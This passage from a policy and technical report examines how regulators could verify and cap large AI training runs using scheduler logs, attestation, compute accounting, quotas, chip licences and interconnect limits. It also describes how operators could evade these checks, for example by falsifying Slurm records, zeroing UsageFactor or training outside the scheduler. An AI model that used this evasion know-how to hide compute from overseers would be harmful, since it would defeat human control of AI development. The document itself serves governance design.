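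Whistleblowers are more likely to expose the largest runs, which need more sites and therefore more people. MIRI expected a secret network to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and considered it impossible to keep so many people quiet. Rahman's simulations involve fewer than 5,000 sites for 10^26 FLOP and far fewer for 10^25, so a run at the lower threshold might need only a small, trusted team.

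None of the measures in the table uses scheduler records, since a developer who hides a cluster won't report its jobs either. The records could become useful after an inspection. Rahman argues that finding one site can expose the whole operation. Inspectors could trace the other sites if the job log showed when the first site exchanged updates and network records showed where it sent them. They would have to act quickly, because the owner could delete the logs and some training methods can continue after losing a site.

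A chip registry can help expose a split training run because spreading a run over many small sites takes more chips than using a single cluster. If most chips are registered, thousands of missing ones will be hard to explain. Financial investigators could also look for purchases of these chips in company accounts. The registry's main weakness is older chips, because many are already in circulation and cannot report their location, and newer training methods can combine them with other types of chip in a single run.

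## Proving that job records are true

Estimating compute, adding up split jobs and identifying the customer all depend on accurate job records. An operator with administrator rights can falsify those records in a few seconds. For example, the operator could edit a job in Slurm's database, changing its GPU count from 1,024 to 64 and shortening the list of machines to match. Anyone who then looked up the job would find 13,824 GPU-hours instead of 221,184. The operator could also delete the job's record, along with the database's history of the change.

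A regulator who trusts the cloud provider running a cluster has little need for the techniques in this section. When a developer owns its cluster, these techniques can make false records easier to detect, but each leaves some gaps.

### Measuring the scheduler's software

When a server starts, its built-in firmware loads a small program that loads the operating system, which then loads everything else, including Slurm. With measured boot, each program in this chain calculates a hash of the next one before starting it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The server stores the hashes in a security chip, where software can add hashes but can't remove or replace them until the machine restarts.

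The security chip also holds a secret key that is designed never to leave it. To check the server, a regulator sends it a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the stored hashes. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old answer. The regulator then compares the hashes with those of approved software. Slurm suits this kind of attestation because its code is public, so a regulator can build an approved version and compute the expected hashes.

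If the hashes match, the regulator knows that a machine with this key loaded approved software when it last started. The hashes also have to cover the settings, the plugins and the database program, because a genuine copy of Slurm keeps no job records when it runs with the "nojobs" setting. An administrator who can log in to the approved system could still edit the database afterwards. To prevent this, the regulator would have to require a version that administrators can't log in to, and administrators would probably object because they sometimes need to repair the system. The operator could also keep one approved server for the regulator to check while another scheduler ran the cluster.

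*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how rival states could check each other's AI development. It relies on secure boot, a stricter feature that refuses to start unapproved software instead of just leaving evidence of it. The hardware's maker usually decides which software to approve, though the paper suggests a verifier might be able to take over that role. A single check isn't enough, because the owner could restart the machine with different software an hour later. A verifier could check at random times and demand quick answers, or the hardware could count how many times the machine runs without the approved software.

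### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

To protect the records, the scheduler's server could keep an append-only log, in which software can add entries but can't change old ones without detection. The server would number and sign each entry and include the hash of the entry before it. If an administrator changed the GPU count in entry 5,000, that entry's hash would no longer match the one stored in entry 5,001. To keep the operator from rewriting all the later entries undetected, the server would send its latest hash to the regulator, perhaps every hour. A hash is typically only 32 bytes long and doesn't reveal the records, which stay with the operator until the regulator asks for them.

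The server should log each job when it starts, so that the operator can't decide what to record after seeing how the run turns out. The log must also allow legitimate changes, since users edit comments and administrators delete old records to save space. An edit would become a new entry that refers to the old one, and a deletion would leave a numbered gap for the operator to explain.

A regulator that receives a log's hash can be confident that the entries haven't changed since the hash arrived, but an entry may have been false from the start. Even an unmodified scheduler accepts any job name, so an engineer could call a training run "weather-forecast" and get a correctly signed record under that name.

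The log also has no entries for work that bypasses the scheduler. An administrator could mark 128 nodes as out of service, log in to them directly and train a model for nine days, and the log would show only a long repair.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft written for use between rival states, describes a way to handle false labels. Devices on the network cables hash the data that passes between machines, and the verifier receives only the signed hashes. The operator keeps the data and a list of which hashes belong to which piece of work. The verifier treats this list as unproven and later picks random samples to check. The operator has to produce the original data for those samples inside a sealed facility, where a computer compares it with the hashes. A regulator could treat job names the same way, so an operator who logged a job as a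 weather forecast would have to be ready to produce the data behind it.

### What the GPUs can sign

Some AI chips can also sign statements about themselves. According to Baker and colleagues, NVIDIA, Google, Huawei and Graphcore have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing. This feature hides a program and its data even from the machine's owner, and can produce a signature showing which program a result came from.

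The simplest way for a regulator to use signed statements from GPUs is to identify the chips. If 1,024 GPUs of one model each sign a statement with their own key, the regulator knows that the operator has access to at least 1,024 genuine chips of that model and knows which firmware they run. If the GPUs do this every hour, the regulator can check that the chips listed for job 48213 were switched on at the time. The regulator can't tell from these statements alone how much computation the chips did or whether the operator has other chips that didn't sign.

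Baker and colleagues propose going further with workload certificates, signed records of the code and data that produced a model. A certificate could also include the GPU-hours used. A limited open-source version already exists, but ensuring that certificates cover every workload is much harder. A developer could expand a cluster of certificate-issuing chips with chips that don't issue certificates, so each chip would have to check its neighbours' software before working with them. Each chip could also record how many certificates it has issued on a counter that nobody can turn back, which would expose deletions. A developer might also disguise a model's weights as ordinary output, and Baker and colleagues list detecting this as an open problem.

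People with physical access have repeatedly broken secure hardware, and a cluster's owner has unlimited access to its chips. Ansari therefore argues that unbreakable governance hardware is unrealistic and that the hardware should be tamper-evident, so that an attack leaves marks an inspector can find. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, works on a similar principle.

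The telemetry classifiers described earlier have the same weakness. Rahman and Tajdari attach three hardware conditions to using their classifier on a cluster whose owner might cheat:

- **Protected readings.** The monitoring program must read the GPU's counters in a way that the owner can't tamper with. Otherwise the owner can supply invented numbers.
- **A signed channel.** The hardware must sign the readings on their way to the verifier and include a fresh random number. Otherwise the owner can replay yesterday's inference readings while training a model today.
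- **Secure boot for the monitoring program.** This has to cover the classifier too. Otherwise the owner can swap in a version that labels everything as inference.

Gargiulo and Kulp agree that no amount of extra training would help a classifier detect replayed readings. Their coil around a GPU's power cables avoids this problem, but a regulator would probably have to monitor the site continuously to rely on it.

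### Accounting for every GPU-hour

If a data center trained a model on 128 nodes that it had reported as under repair, signed job records wouldn't reveal the training, but compute accounting might. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which a data center keeps a registry of what its chips did and a verifier checks the entries. The data center then has to show that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a forbidden training run.

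Suppose an operator has 10,000 H100s. Over 30 days they can supply:

10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million GPU-hours

If the job logs explain 6.5 million of these, 700,000 are missing. At 40% utilisation, the missing hours would be enough for:

700,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 10^24 FLOP

That is a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of the US threshold. An operator that hid this much compute every month could reach the EU threshold in about ten months.

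But a gap of just under 10% is also normal. Chips break down or sit idle between jobs, and failures and maintenance took up to a tenth of the time when Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B. The regulator would have to find out whether the chips were idle during the missing hours. Idle chips use much less power than busy ones, so a power meter on each rack could answer this in many cases.

The same percentage gap matters more on a larger cluster. With a million H100s, it would be enough for a 10^26 FLOP run every month.

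The regulator also needs an accurate count of the operator's chips. An operator that owned 12,000 H100s but declared 10,000 could hide another 1.44 million GPU-hours a month, twice the gap in the example. Compute accounting therefore requires chip registries and inspections.

An operator could also hide training inside a declared job by claiming that the job took longer than it did. Baker and colleagues suggest three ways to check for this. One is to assume that the job ran efficiently and calculate how many GPU-hours it should have needed:

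GPU-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × achievable utilisation)

For Llama 3.1 405B, with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and an assumed utilisation of 50%, this gives about 21 million H100-hours. Meta reported 30.84 million, so about 9.5 million would be unexplained. At 40% utilisation, a developer could use those hours to train a secret model with 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. An honest developer could fail this test just by being less efficient than the verifier assumed. Assuming 40% instead would reduce the gap to about 4 million hours, but it would let an unusually efficient cheater hide more training. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help slow developers improve their efficiency.

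Another way to check job records is to estimate the number of operations from the chips' power use. This is difficult because the energy needed for each operation depends on the type of calculation, the chip's speed and temperature, and how much data it moves. Utilisation can also range from less than 1% to about 90%, depending on the job and the hardware.

The verifier could also check whether power use over time matches the pattern the declared job should produce. A developer might get around this by running the declared job in fewer hours while keeping the same power pattern. Baker and colleagues don't know how feasible that is. They think outside measurements are best suited to situations where a small share of the compute can acceptably go unexplained.

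### Checking what a job did

Compute accounting is only useful if someone can confirm that a declared job really was what the operator claims. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to do this for training. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) The scheme has four steps:

1. At random moments, each chip's firmware briefly pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The developer keeps this snapshot. The firmware stores its hash on the chip or sends a signed copy of the hash to a server.
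2. The developer also keeps a training transcript, which contains the training data in order, the settings and full copies of the weights saved along the way.
3. An inspector picks chips at random, reads their hashes and asks for the snapshot and transcript that match each one.
4. The verifier picks short segments of the transcript, repeats the training from one saved copy to the next and checks that the result is nearly the same. It won't be identical, because small variations in the hardware affect the calculations.

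Scheduler records could link a hash to a job. If a GPU stored a hash on 5 March, the log would show which job was using the GPU at the time, and the developer would have to explain what that job was. A developer who had described a training run as a weather forecast would struggle to produce a forecasting program that matched the hash.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed et al., 2024) also concludes that data center inspections would probably need chips with activity logs to detect unauthorised training. Without these logs, an inspector can count the chips in a building but can't see what they ran before the visit.

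Shavit's inspectors would need to inspect only a small share of the chips. Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100s and secretly uses some of them for a run of about 10^25 FLOP. At full speed, about 3,800 chips could finish the run in 30 days. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of those 3,800 will have saved at least one, so a randomly chosen chip from the full 100,000 has about a 3.6% chance of holding evidence. Shavit calculated that inspecting 771 chips a year, or about 64 a month, would give a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end. For a run of about 10^26 FLOP, 60 chips a year would be enough.

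These figures apply to runs at least twice as large as the limit, because a snapshot taken before a run reaches the limit isn't evidence of a violation. They also assume the inspector knows about all 100,000 chips.

Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could detect a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world, compared with the IAEA's 280 inspectors in 2021. Shavit assumed there were ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. The real total is probably well above that now, since Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA alone shipped nearly 4 million data center GPUs in 2023. The number of inspections needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of chips.

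The snapshots would slow training slightly. On a cluster of 16,000 GPUs, taking one snapshot per GPU every ten days would mean taking one about every minute. If all the GPUs had to pause for one second each time, the run would lose about 2% of its time.

Re-running segments takes more compute. Repeating 1% of the training of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 308,000 H100-hours, or 13 days on a cluster of 1,000 H100s. Both sides would have to trust that cluster, because the developer's data and weights would be on it. Shavit suggests disconnecting it from outside networks and letting only the result of the check leave.

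The scheme could also reveal that a developer had split one run into a sequence of jobs. Shavit would require every run to start from random weights, generated by a known method that the verifier can repeat, so that nobody could present a continuation as a new run. Fine-tuning always starts from an existing model, so a developer would presumably have to attach the fine-tuning transcript to that of the original run.

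The weakest part of the scheme is the transcript check. Researchers have created false transcripts that passed an early version of it. A cheating developer would also have the real transcript, and might use more compute on a forgery than on the training itself. Baker and colleagues list extra tests that a forgery would have to pass. One is whether the model remembers its most recent training data best, as models usually do. Another is whether its errors fall along a predictable curve as training continues.

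A developer could also log a hash of its training data before the run begins, which would make it much harder to invent a different history afterwards. This works for ordinary pre-training, but it's not clear how it could work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training data during the run.

Shavit saw no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish AI training from other work, so he expected some chips to be exempt from monitoring. The 2026 classifiers could reduce the need for these exemptions if the verifier can trust the readings.

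### Six layers of verification

In Baker and colleagues' framework, organisations confidentially declare which large clusters they own and what they use them for. A job log would be part of this declaration. A verifier then has to check that the declared uses are accurate and follow the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses or clusters. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent "layers", each a way to check declarations. The table applies each layer to job 48213.

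| Layer | How it could check the job record | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in the chips | The GPUs sign certificates of the code and data they used | The owner has the chips and may find a way to break them |
| Network taps | Devices on the cables record samples of the data passing between machines | The fastest connections are very hard to tap |
| Analog sensors | Power readings help show whether the GPUs were doing the declared work, and the verifier re-runs parts of it | Large margins of error |
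| Whistleblowers | An engineer who knows what the job trained reports a false record | Only works if someone who knows is willing to talk |
| Staff interviews | The verifier asks engineers about the job and compares their answers | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Another government looks for evidence of hidden training | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Each layer is meant to verify compliance on its own if fully developed, and using several makes cheating riskier. For example, an operator that forged its scheduler logs would need administrators to keep the secret. Published contributor lists have 287 names for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. A secret project could involve far fewer people, especially as AI takes over more of the engineering.

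The staff-based layers need no new technology, so governments could use them soonest. Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to remain possible to circumvent until researchers make substantial progress.

Signatures from chips are only as trustworthy as the companies that make the chips. An American regulator might accept NVIDIA's signature as evidence about an American developer, but China would have little reason to accept it as evidence about the US government. To avoid relying on any single maker, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes having several devices from different suppliers calculate the same hashes, so that the results can be compared.

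### What exists in 2026

A regulator could use some of these tools now, but nobody has built the ones that would provide the strongest evidence against a cheating owner.

| Tool | State of development |
| --- | --- |
| Billing records | In use at cloud providers |
| Secure boot and Confidential Computing | In products, but probably not secure enough against a determined state |
| Workload certificates | A limited open-source version |
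| Telemetry classifier | Tested on up to eight GPUs, without the protected hardware it needs |
| Outside power probe | Tested on one H200 |
| Network taps with later checks of random samples | A draft design |
| Weight snapshots and reliable transcript checks | A proposal with unsolved research problems |
| Tamper-resistant meter for FLOP inside the chip | No working prototype |

The UK's AI Security Institute used confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests on AI models. The pilot shows that outsiders can run agreed tests on a model without taking possession of it. Proving that a company has declared all its training is much harder.

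Signed scheduler logs would be easier to build than anything in the lower half of the table, because they need only ordinary servers and changes to open-source software. They would make it harder for an operator to change its records later. A regulator would still need compute accounting and evidence from the chips or outside sensors to detect training that was never recorded.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, which would then take another 4 years to become sufficiently widespread. If the companies started in December 2026, the mechanisms would be sufficiently widespread between mid-2032 and late 2034. Many of the chips sold in the meantime would lack them. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

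Adding equipment to chips that operators already own could be faster. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably take less than two years to design and test one kind of secure processor, which would sit beside an existing AI chip and monitor it. Baker and colleagues report that research on this family of devices received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, about the price of 137 H100s.

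## Capping a training run through quotas and admission checks

University clusters have capped each user's computing for decades, mostly so that one research group can't take every machine. An administrator can limit how many GPUs a group holds at once, how long a job runs, or how many GPU-hours the group uses in total. A government that wanted to cap training runs could use these limits with little new code, as long as whoever administers the cluster wants the cap to work.

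A limit on chips held at once only slows a training run. A group allowed to hold 1,024 H100s can keep them indefinitely and would eventually pass any compute threshold. A limit on total GPU-hours would end the run near the threshold no matter how many chips it used. The US remote-access rule of November 2026 limits only chips held at once.

### Limits in Slurm

Slurm administrators can attach limits to a user, an account or a "quality of service" (QOS), which is a named set of rules for jobs. SchedMD's *Resource Limits* lists dozens of these limits, and the table shows the five that matter most here. TRES means a trackable resource, such as a GPU.

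| Setting | What it limits | What Slurm does at the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MaxTRESPerJob | GPUs in one job | Leaves the job in the queue, or rejects it if the administrator prefers |
| MaxWallDurationPerJob | The length of one job | Rejects the job |
| MaxTRESMinsPerJob | GPU-minutes in one job | Kills the job |
| GrpTRES | GPUs that a group's jobs hold at once | Makes new jobs wait until others finish |
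| GrpTRESMins | GPU-minutes that a group's jobs use in total | Kills the running jobs and starts no more |

Per-job limits would do little to cap a training run, since engineers already divide long runs into many jobs. GrpTRESMins is the useful setting because it limits the total resources used by past and present jobs.

Slurm enforces account limits only if an administrator sets AccountingStorageEnforce to "limits" or "safe". Suppose a group has 15 million GPU-minutes left and submits a 14-day job on 1,024 GPUs, which could use 20.6 million. Under "limits", the job starts, and Slurm kills it after about ten days. Under "safe", the job waits in the queue, because Slurm starts only jobs that can finish within the allowance.

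In "safe" mode, Slurm never kills a job for exceeding a limit, even if an administrator lowers the limit after the job starts. A regulator who halved a company's allowance might therefore wait two weeks to see any effect. To stop a job immediately, the administrator could cancel it or delete the group's entry in the database, which cancels all of the group's running and waiting jobs.

A developer whose job is killed loses the work since the last save but keeps the weights, and could continue training on another cluster that has no cap.

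Administrators can also write their own checks as submission plugins, often in the simple programming language Lua. SchedMD provides a sample that rejects any request for GPUs that doesn't name their type. Otherwise, if a user limited to one GPU of a particular type asks for two GPUs without naming a type, Slurm may allocate two of the restricted type. A cap measured in H100-minutes would need the same check.

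A plugin that enforced a cap would have to check changes to existing jobs as well as new requests, or a user could submit a small job and then enlarge it. It would also matter who can edit the plugin. Customers of the GPU cloud TensorWave can edit it themselves. According to TensorWave's *job submission lua plugin*, the check is stored in a file in the customer's own folder, and one command applies any changes to it.

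### Limits in Kubernetes

Kubernetes' built-in quotas limit only the resources a team holds at one time. Kubernetes' *Resource Quotas* explains that an administrator sets a quota for a namespace, and the API server rejects any request that would exceed it, returning the error "403 Forbidden". In an example from the software company D2iQ, *GPU Resource Quotas Not Reporting Values*, a user has a quota of three GPUs. The count of GPUs in use rises from 1/3 to 3/3 as programs start, then falls back to 1/3 as they finish. Past use doesn't count toward the quota, so a team could use its full quota all year. To cap GPU-hours, an operator would have to add a program that counts them.

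The Kubernetes documentation advises administrators to restrict who can change or delete a quota, for example with an admission policy, a rule that the API server applies to incoming requests. An admission policy could also reject any GPU request without a permit number. But somebody must be able to edit the policy, and on an owned cluster the owner's staff can do so.

Kueue, the add-on that holds a job until there is enough quota for all its pods, comes closest to what a regulator would need. According to Kueue's *Admission*, it first reserves the quota, then waits for every admission check to approve the job. Administrators can write their own checks, and components outside the cluster can take part, so one check could wait for an answer from a regulator's server. If a check rejects the job, Kueue evicts it, releases its quota and deactivates it. The user can reactivate the job by changing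 one field, though it would presumably face the same check again.

Kueue can also stop running jobs when another team needs its quota back. It first stops the jobs of teams that are borrowing quota, then those with the lowest priority, then those that started most recently. This order makes sense for sharing machines, but a large training run that started months ago would tend to be among the last to stop. Kueue's *Fair Sharing* describes a feature that accounts for past use, but the feature only moves heavy users back in the queue.

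### Setting a 10^25 FLOP cap

A regulator would state a cap in FLOP, and Slurm needs it in GPU-minutes. For H100s at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, the earlier compute formula gives:

10^25 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 4.2 × 10^8 GPU-minutes

If the developer charged the whole run to an account named "modelx", an administrator could set the cap with one command:

sacctmgr modify account modelx set GrpTRESMins=gres/gpu=421000000

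At peak speed, the same chips would need only 1.7 × 10^8 GPU-minutes, or half that if they used 8-bit numbers. The table applies each figure to the GPU-hours Meta reported for Llama 3.1. Only the 405B model actually took more than 10^25 FLOP.

| Speed the regulator assumes | Cap in H100-hours | 8B model | 70B model | 405B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% of 16-bit peak | 7.0 million | Finishes | Just finishes | Stops at 23% |
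| 16-bit peak | 2.8 million | Finishes | Stops at 40% | Stops at 9% |
| 8-bit peak | 1.4 million | Stops at 96% | Stops at 20% | Stops at 5% |

A cap based on the 8-bit peak speed would prevent anyone using H100s in these formats from exceeding 10^25 FLOP. But it would also have stopped the training of Meta's 8B model, which took about a fourteenth as much compute. Peak-speed caps most restrict developers who use their chips inefficiently, who are probably more often small companies and universities than leading laboratories. A developer at 20% utilisation would have to stop at 2 × 10^24 FLOP under a cap based on the 16-bit peak speed.

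Assuming 40% utilisation would restrict most developers less but make the cap less reliable. The cap would still stop a developer at 20% utilisation halfway to the threshold, while one at 60% could reach 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer training in 8-bit numbers could exceed even that.

Parties to a treaty banning larger runs would probably want a peak-speed figure, because each side would worry more about cheating by the other than about wasted chips. For a domestic rule, a regulator could start with the peak figure and raise the allowance for any developer whose training log shows lower utilisation. Reaching the cap would then prompt a review of the log, and only developers who refused to share it would have to stop early.

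By default, Slurm gradually stops counting old usage toward GrpTRESMins, which suits fair sharing but would undermine a legal cap. If the half-life of counted usage is seven days, a group that runs steadily never has more than about ten days' usage counted against it. A group with fewer than about 29,000 H100s could then train forever without reaching the cap of 4.2 × 10^8 GPU-minutes. An administrator can turn this decay off.

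Another setting, UsageFactor, multiplies the usage that a job adds to the total. An operator could leave the cap in place but run the training under a QOS with a UsageFactor of zero, so that its jobs add nothing. GrpTRESMins also works only with one of Slurm's priority plugins, so a regulator would have to inspect the whole configuration, not just the value of the cap.

NVIDIA's newer B200 has about 2.3 times the TPP of an H100, so the same cap in GPU-minutes would allow about 2.3 times as much training on B200s. Slurm can give each type of chip a weight and cap the weighted total, but somebody has to update the weights whenever new chips arrive.

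### What a legal cap would need

The laws described earlier impose duties on developers whose models pass a threshold, but they don't cap training. A legal cap would need someone outside the company to decide who may exceed it, and a way for the scheduler to verify that decision.

A regulator could issue a permit, a short file signed with its secret key. The permit could name the developer, the model and the approved clusters, and set an expiry date and an allowance in GPU-minutes. Engineers would attach it to each job. A Slurm plugin or a Kueue admission check would verify the signature and confirm that enough of the allowance remained.

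The permit would have to cover a whole run, because an official who had to approve every restart while Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model would have received more than eight requests a day. If a run used several clusters, they would need to share one total, or the developer could use the full allowance on each. Small jobs would need an exemption, since no regulator could process a request from every student, but a developer might then try to split a run into exempt pieces.

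The cluster can check a signed file even when the regulator's server is down. If every job needed live approval from the server before starting, the operator would have to either start jobs without approval or leave chips idle during an outage. At $2 per GPU-hour, 16,000 idle H100s cost $768,000 a day.

Wrongful stops are likely, because estimates of utilisation can be off by a factor of two and automatic counting can misclassify inference as training. Ansari describes a version of Egan and Heim's scheme in which providers set warnings at fixed fractions of the threshold. A warning at 80% would give the developer time to dispute the count or apply for a larger allowance. At the limit, the scheduler should let the program save its weights before stopping it. The developer would need a quick appeal to somebody other than the official who ordered the stop. It could keep serving its existing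 customers during the appeal.

Attackers would have reason to target the system that approves and stops training. Someone who stole the regulator's signing key could issue a permit for a forbidden run. Someone able to revoke permits could halt a competitor's work, or every large run in a country at once. Dividing the key among several officials would help. It would also help if revoking a permit blocked new jobs but required further signatures to kill running ones.

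International versions divide the key among governments. Ansari reports that nobody has built a prototype, and that designers haven't settled who would hold the keys, how to choose the signatories and what happens when a signatory doesn't answer. If every government had to sign, any one of them could veto any run. A majority rule would avoid that, but a group of allies could then outvote a rival.

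None of this would restrain an operator who removed the plugin or trained a model without using the scheduler. Attestation could reveal a modified scheduler, but it wouldn't stop the job.

### Caps in the chip

To cap training by an operator who owns the cluster, a regulator would need a limit that the operator's administrators can't edit. One proposal, an "offline licensing" scheme from RAND that Ansari describes, would cut a GPU to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. At that speed, training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s would take 22 years instead of about 80 days. Intel already sells a similar product, Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for payment.

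A more ambitious design by the researcher Petrie would put thousands of small security blocks on each chip. Each block controls circuitry the chip needs, and holds an allowance that shrinks with use. A new signed licence refills the allowance. If the allowance runs out, the block shuts off its circuitry and the chip stops working properly. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. A different design puts enforcement in one processor in a sealed enclosure, which could permanently disable the chip if somebody tried to open the enclosure. A single processor would be easier to protect physically, but an attacker would only have to defeat that one processor.

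A compute allowance for each chip is poorly suited to capping a training run, because it counts all of the chip's work, whichever model that work is for. If a regulator divided 10^25 FLOP equally among 16,000 H100s, each chip would use up its share in about 18 days at 40% utilisation, whether it was used to train a model or to answer customers' questions. The regulator would have to keep renewing licences for companies with many customers, and would need job records to decide when to refuse a renewal.

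Ansari says these off-switches still need research and development. The political objection may be harder to overcome. A country that imported chips with such a switch would depend on whoever held the keys, and Ansari expects many governments to find that unacceptable.

### Limits on the links between chips

Scher and Thiergart suggest another option, which needs no licence. Slow connections between groups of chips would allow inference but hinder large-scale training. Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed the idea in 2024 and called such a group a "Fixed Set".

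Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured the traffic between two machines with two A100 GPUs each. Training two small language models sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the machines. Answering questions used about 10 kilobytes per second, and generating images, the most demanding kind of inference they tried, peaked at around 700 kilobytes per second. They concluded that a hard limit of 1 megabyte per second would allow inference but keep training from finishing in a reasonable time.

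They also tried DiLoCo, the low-communication method described earlier, with one exchange every 500 steps. It cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Their monitor still easily detected the exchanges, which appeared as bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second.

Their result supports detecting this kind of training more convincingly than preventing it. At 1 megabyte per second, communication alone would take about 116 days for the ordinary run and about 28 hours for the DiLoCo run. If the developer also compressed the data 146-fold, as Covenant-72B's contributors did, the DiLoCo run's communication time would fall to about 11 minutes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test compression. In the earlier example of a 405-billion-parameter model, both savings together brought the average to 18 megabits per second, or about 2.2 megabytes per second. The limit would make that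 run take a little over twice as long, while they expect a reasonable limit to slow training a hundredfold. This assumes that each group of chips can hold a full copy of the model, so the limit would be more effective if the groups were too small to do so.

The limit seems more effective against reinforcement learning that borrows chips from a customer-facing service, as in *ROSE*. A weight update that took 20 seconds over that system's 20-gigabit connection could take about 14 hours at 1 megabyte per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave to future work both reinforcement learning and fine-tuning methods that change few weights.

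An honest inference service would also hit the limit whenever it loaded a model. Copying the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B at 1 megabyte per second would take more than nine days. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest loading the weights through a server the verifier trusts, which could check them and then pass them on at full speed.

In their prototype, the monitoring software runs on the operator's own machines, so the operator could easily fake the readings. They mention a separate prototype that puts the limit on network cards with their own processors. A sturdier version would use cables or chips that can't exceed the limit. Ansari considers bandwidth limits inside the chips speculative, because no such chips exist, but thinks external limits on cluster size are achievable in the near term. One earlier proposal for limits inside the chips would have allowed up to 1 gigabyte per second of communication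 outside each group. That limit is a thousand times looser, and would permit DiLoCo in the 405-billion-parameter example even without compression.

| Cap | Who can raise it | What it limits | State in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slurm's GrpTRESMins | The cluster's administrators | A group's total GPU-minutes | In use |
| Kubernetes quota | The cluster's administrators | GPUs held at once | In use |
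| Signed permit | The regulator, unless administrators remove the check | A run's total GPU-minutes | The scheduler hooks exist, but not the permits |
| Licence in the chip | Whoever holds the signing keys | Each chip's use or speed | Needs research |
| Slow links between groups | Whoever controls the network hardware | Traffic, and so the scale of training | Tested on four GPUs |

### The 2026 proposals to pace AI

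Interest in slowing AI development grew quickly in the second half of 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that the world lacks the "technical and governance tools" to control the speed of progress. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build such tools, but didn't specify any.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, adopted the phrase in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes placing outside evaluators in companies and coordinating first among democracies, then globally. It says that pacing does not mean halting model training. Anthropic had already asked for the government to have the power to block the release of dangerous models. Its June framework would cover models above 10^25 FLOP from companies with large AI revenues or research budgets, according to Quartz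 (2026).

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, goes further and argues that the government should also be able to block training inside a company if the training presents an unacceptable risk, subject to a "well-defined administrative process". That phrase addresses the need for an appeal route, but the passage describes a legal power without naming a technical means of using it. A cooperative company would obey an order to stop, and the evaluators whom Amodei wants inside companies could confirm that training had stopped if they had access to the scheduler.

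Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports the power but expects disputes over it. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that nobody can yet assess risk well enough to avoid contested judgments. A compute cap requires less judgment once the limit is set, though people would still argue about the limit.

Amodei also proposes waiting 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve future models. A scheduler would do little to enforce this, because its ordinary records don't show which model helped write a program. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity can be measured, but by testing the model rather than from job records. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland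 and Westover support the idea but warn that developers could game the measure.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) is the proposal that comes closest to naming a technical means. Companies would disclose how they divide their compute, an independent auditor would check the disclosures, and research that makes models more capable could use no more than 15% of the total. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly improving itself) by a year.

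Larsen and Dean propose a database much like a scheduler's. Each entry would give a workload's GPU-hours, along with details such as its type, user, chips, model and data. Slurm already records the user, chips and hours. Larsen and Dean concede that a company could cheat the basic version, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every pacing rule needs such records, including rules that don't mention compute. For example, a company under a waiting period could break it by using chips that nobody was monitoring.

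A 15% share limits how many chips a company can use at once to improve its models, but it doesn't cap the total compute of a training run. A company with 100,000 H100s could use 15,000 of them for this work. An administrator could enforce the share in Slurm by setting GrpTRES to 15,000 GPUs for the research accounts, provided that engineers charged their jobs to the right accounts. At 40% utilisation, those 15,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 20 days.

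## Privacy and confidentiality objections

The database that Larsen and Dean propose would list every workload's user, chips, model and data. An AI developer could fear that it would expose trade secrets. An engineer could fear that it would permanently record who worked on what, and a foreign ministry renting the same chips could fear that American officials might demand the records. These objections need different answers. For example, a high reporting threshold protects someone who rents a small server but does almost nothing for a company that trains very large models.

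### What a job log reveals about a model

Suppose a developer rents H100s from a cloud provider that keeps a log of the developer's jobs. The log contains no code, data or weights, and the job names are meaningless.

| Job | Name | GPUs | Start | End | State |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 701 | a1 | 64 | 4 May | 6 May | Completed |
| 702 | a2 | 256 | 7 May | 10 May | Completed |
| 703 | a3 | 1,024 | 11 May | 16 May | Completed |
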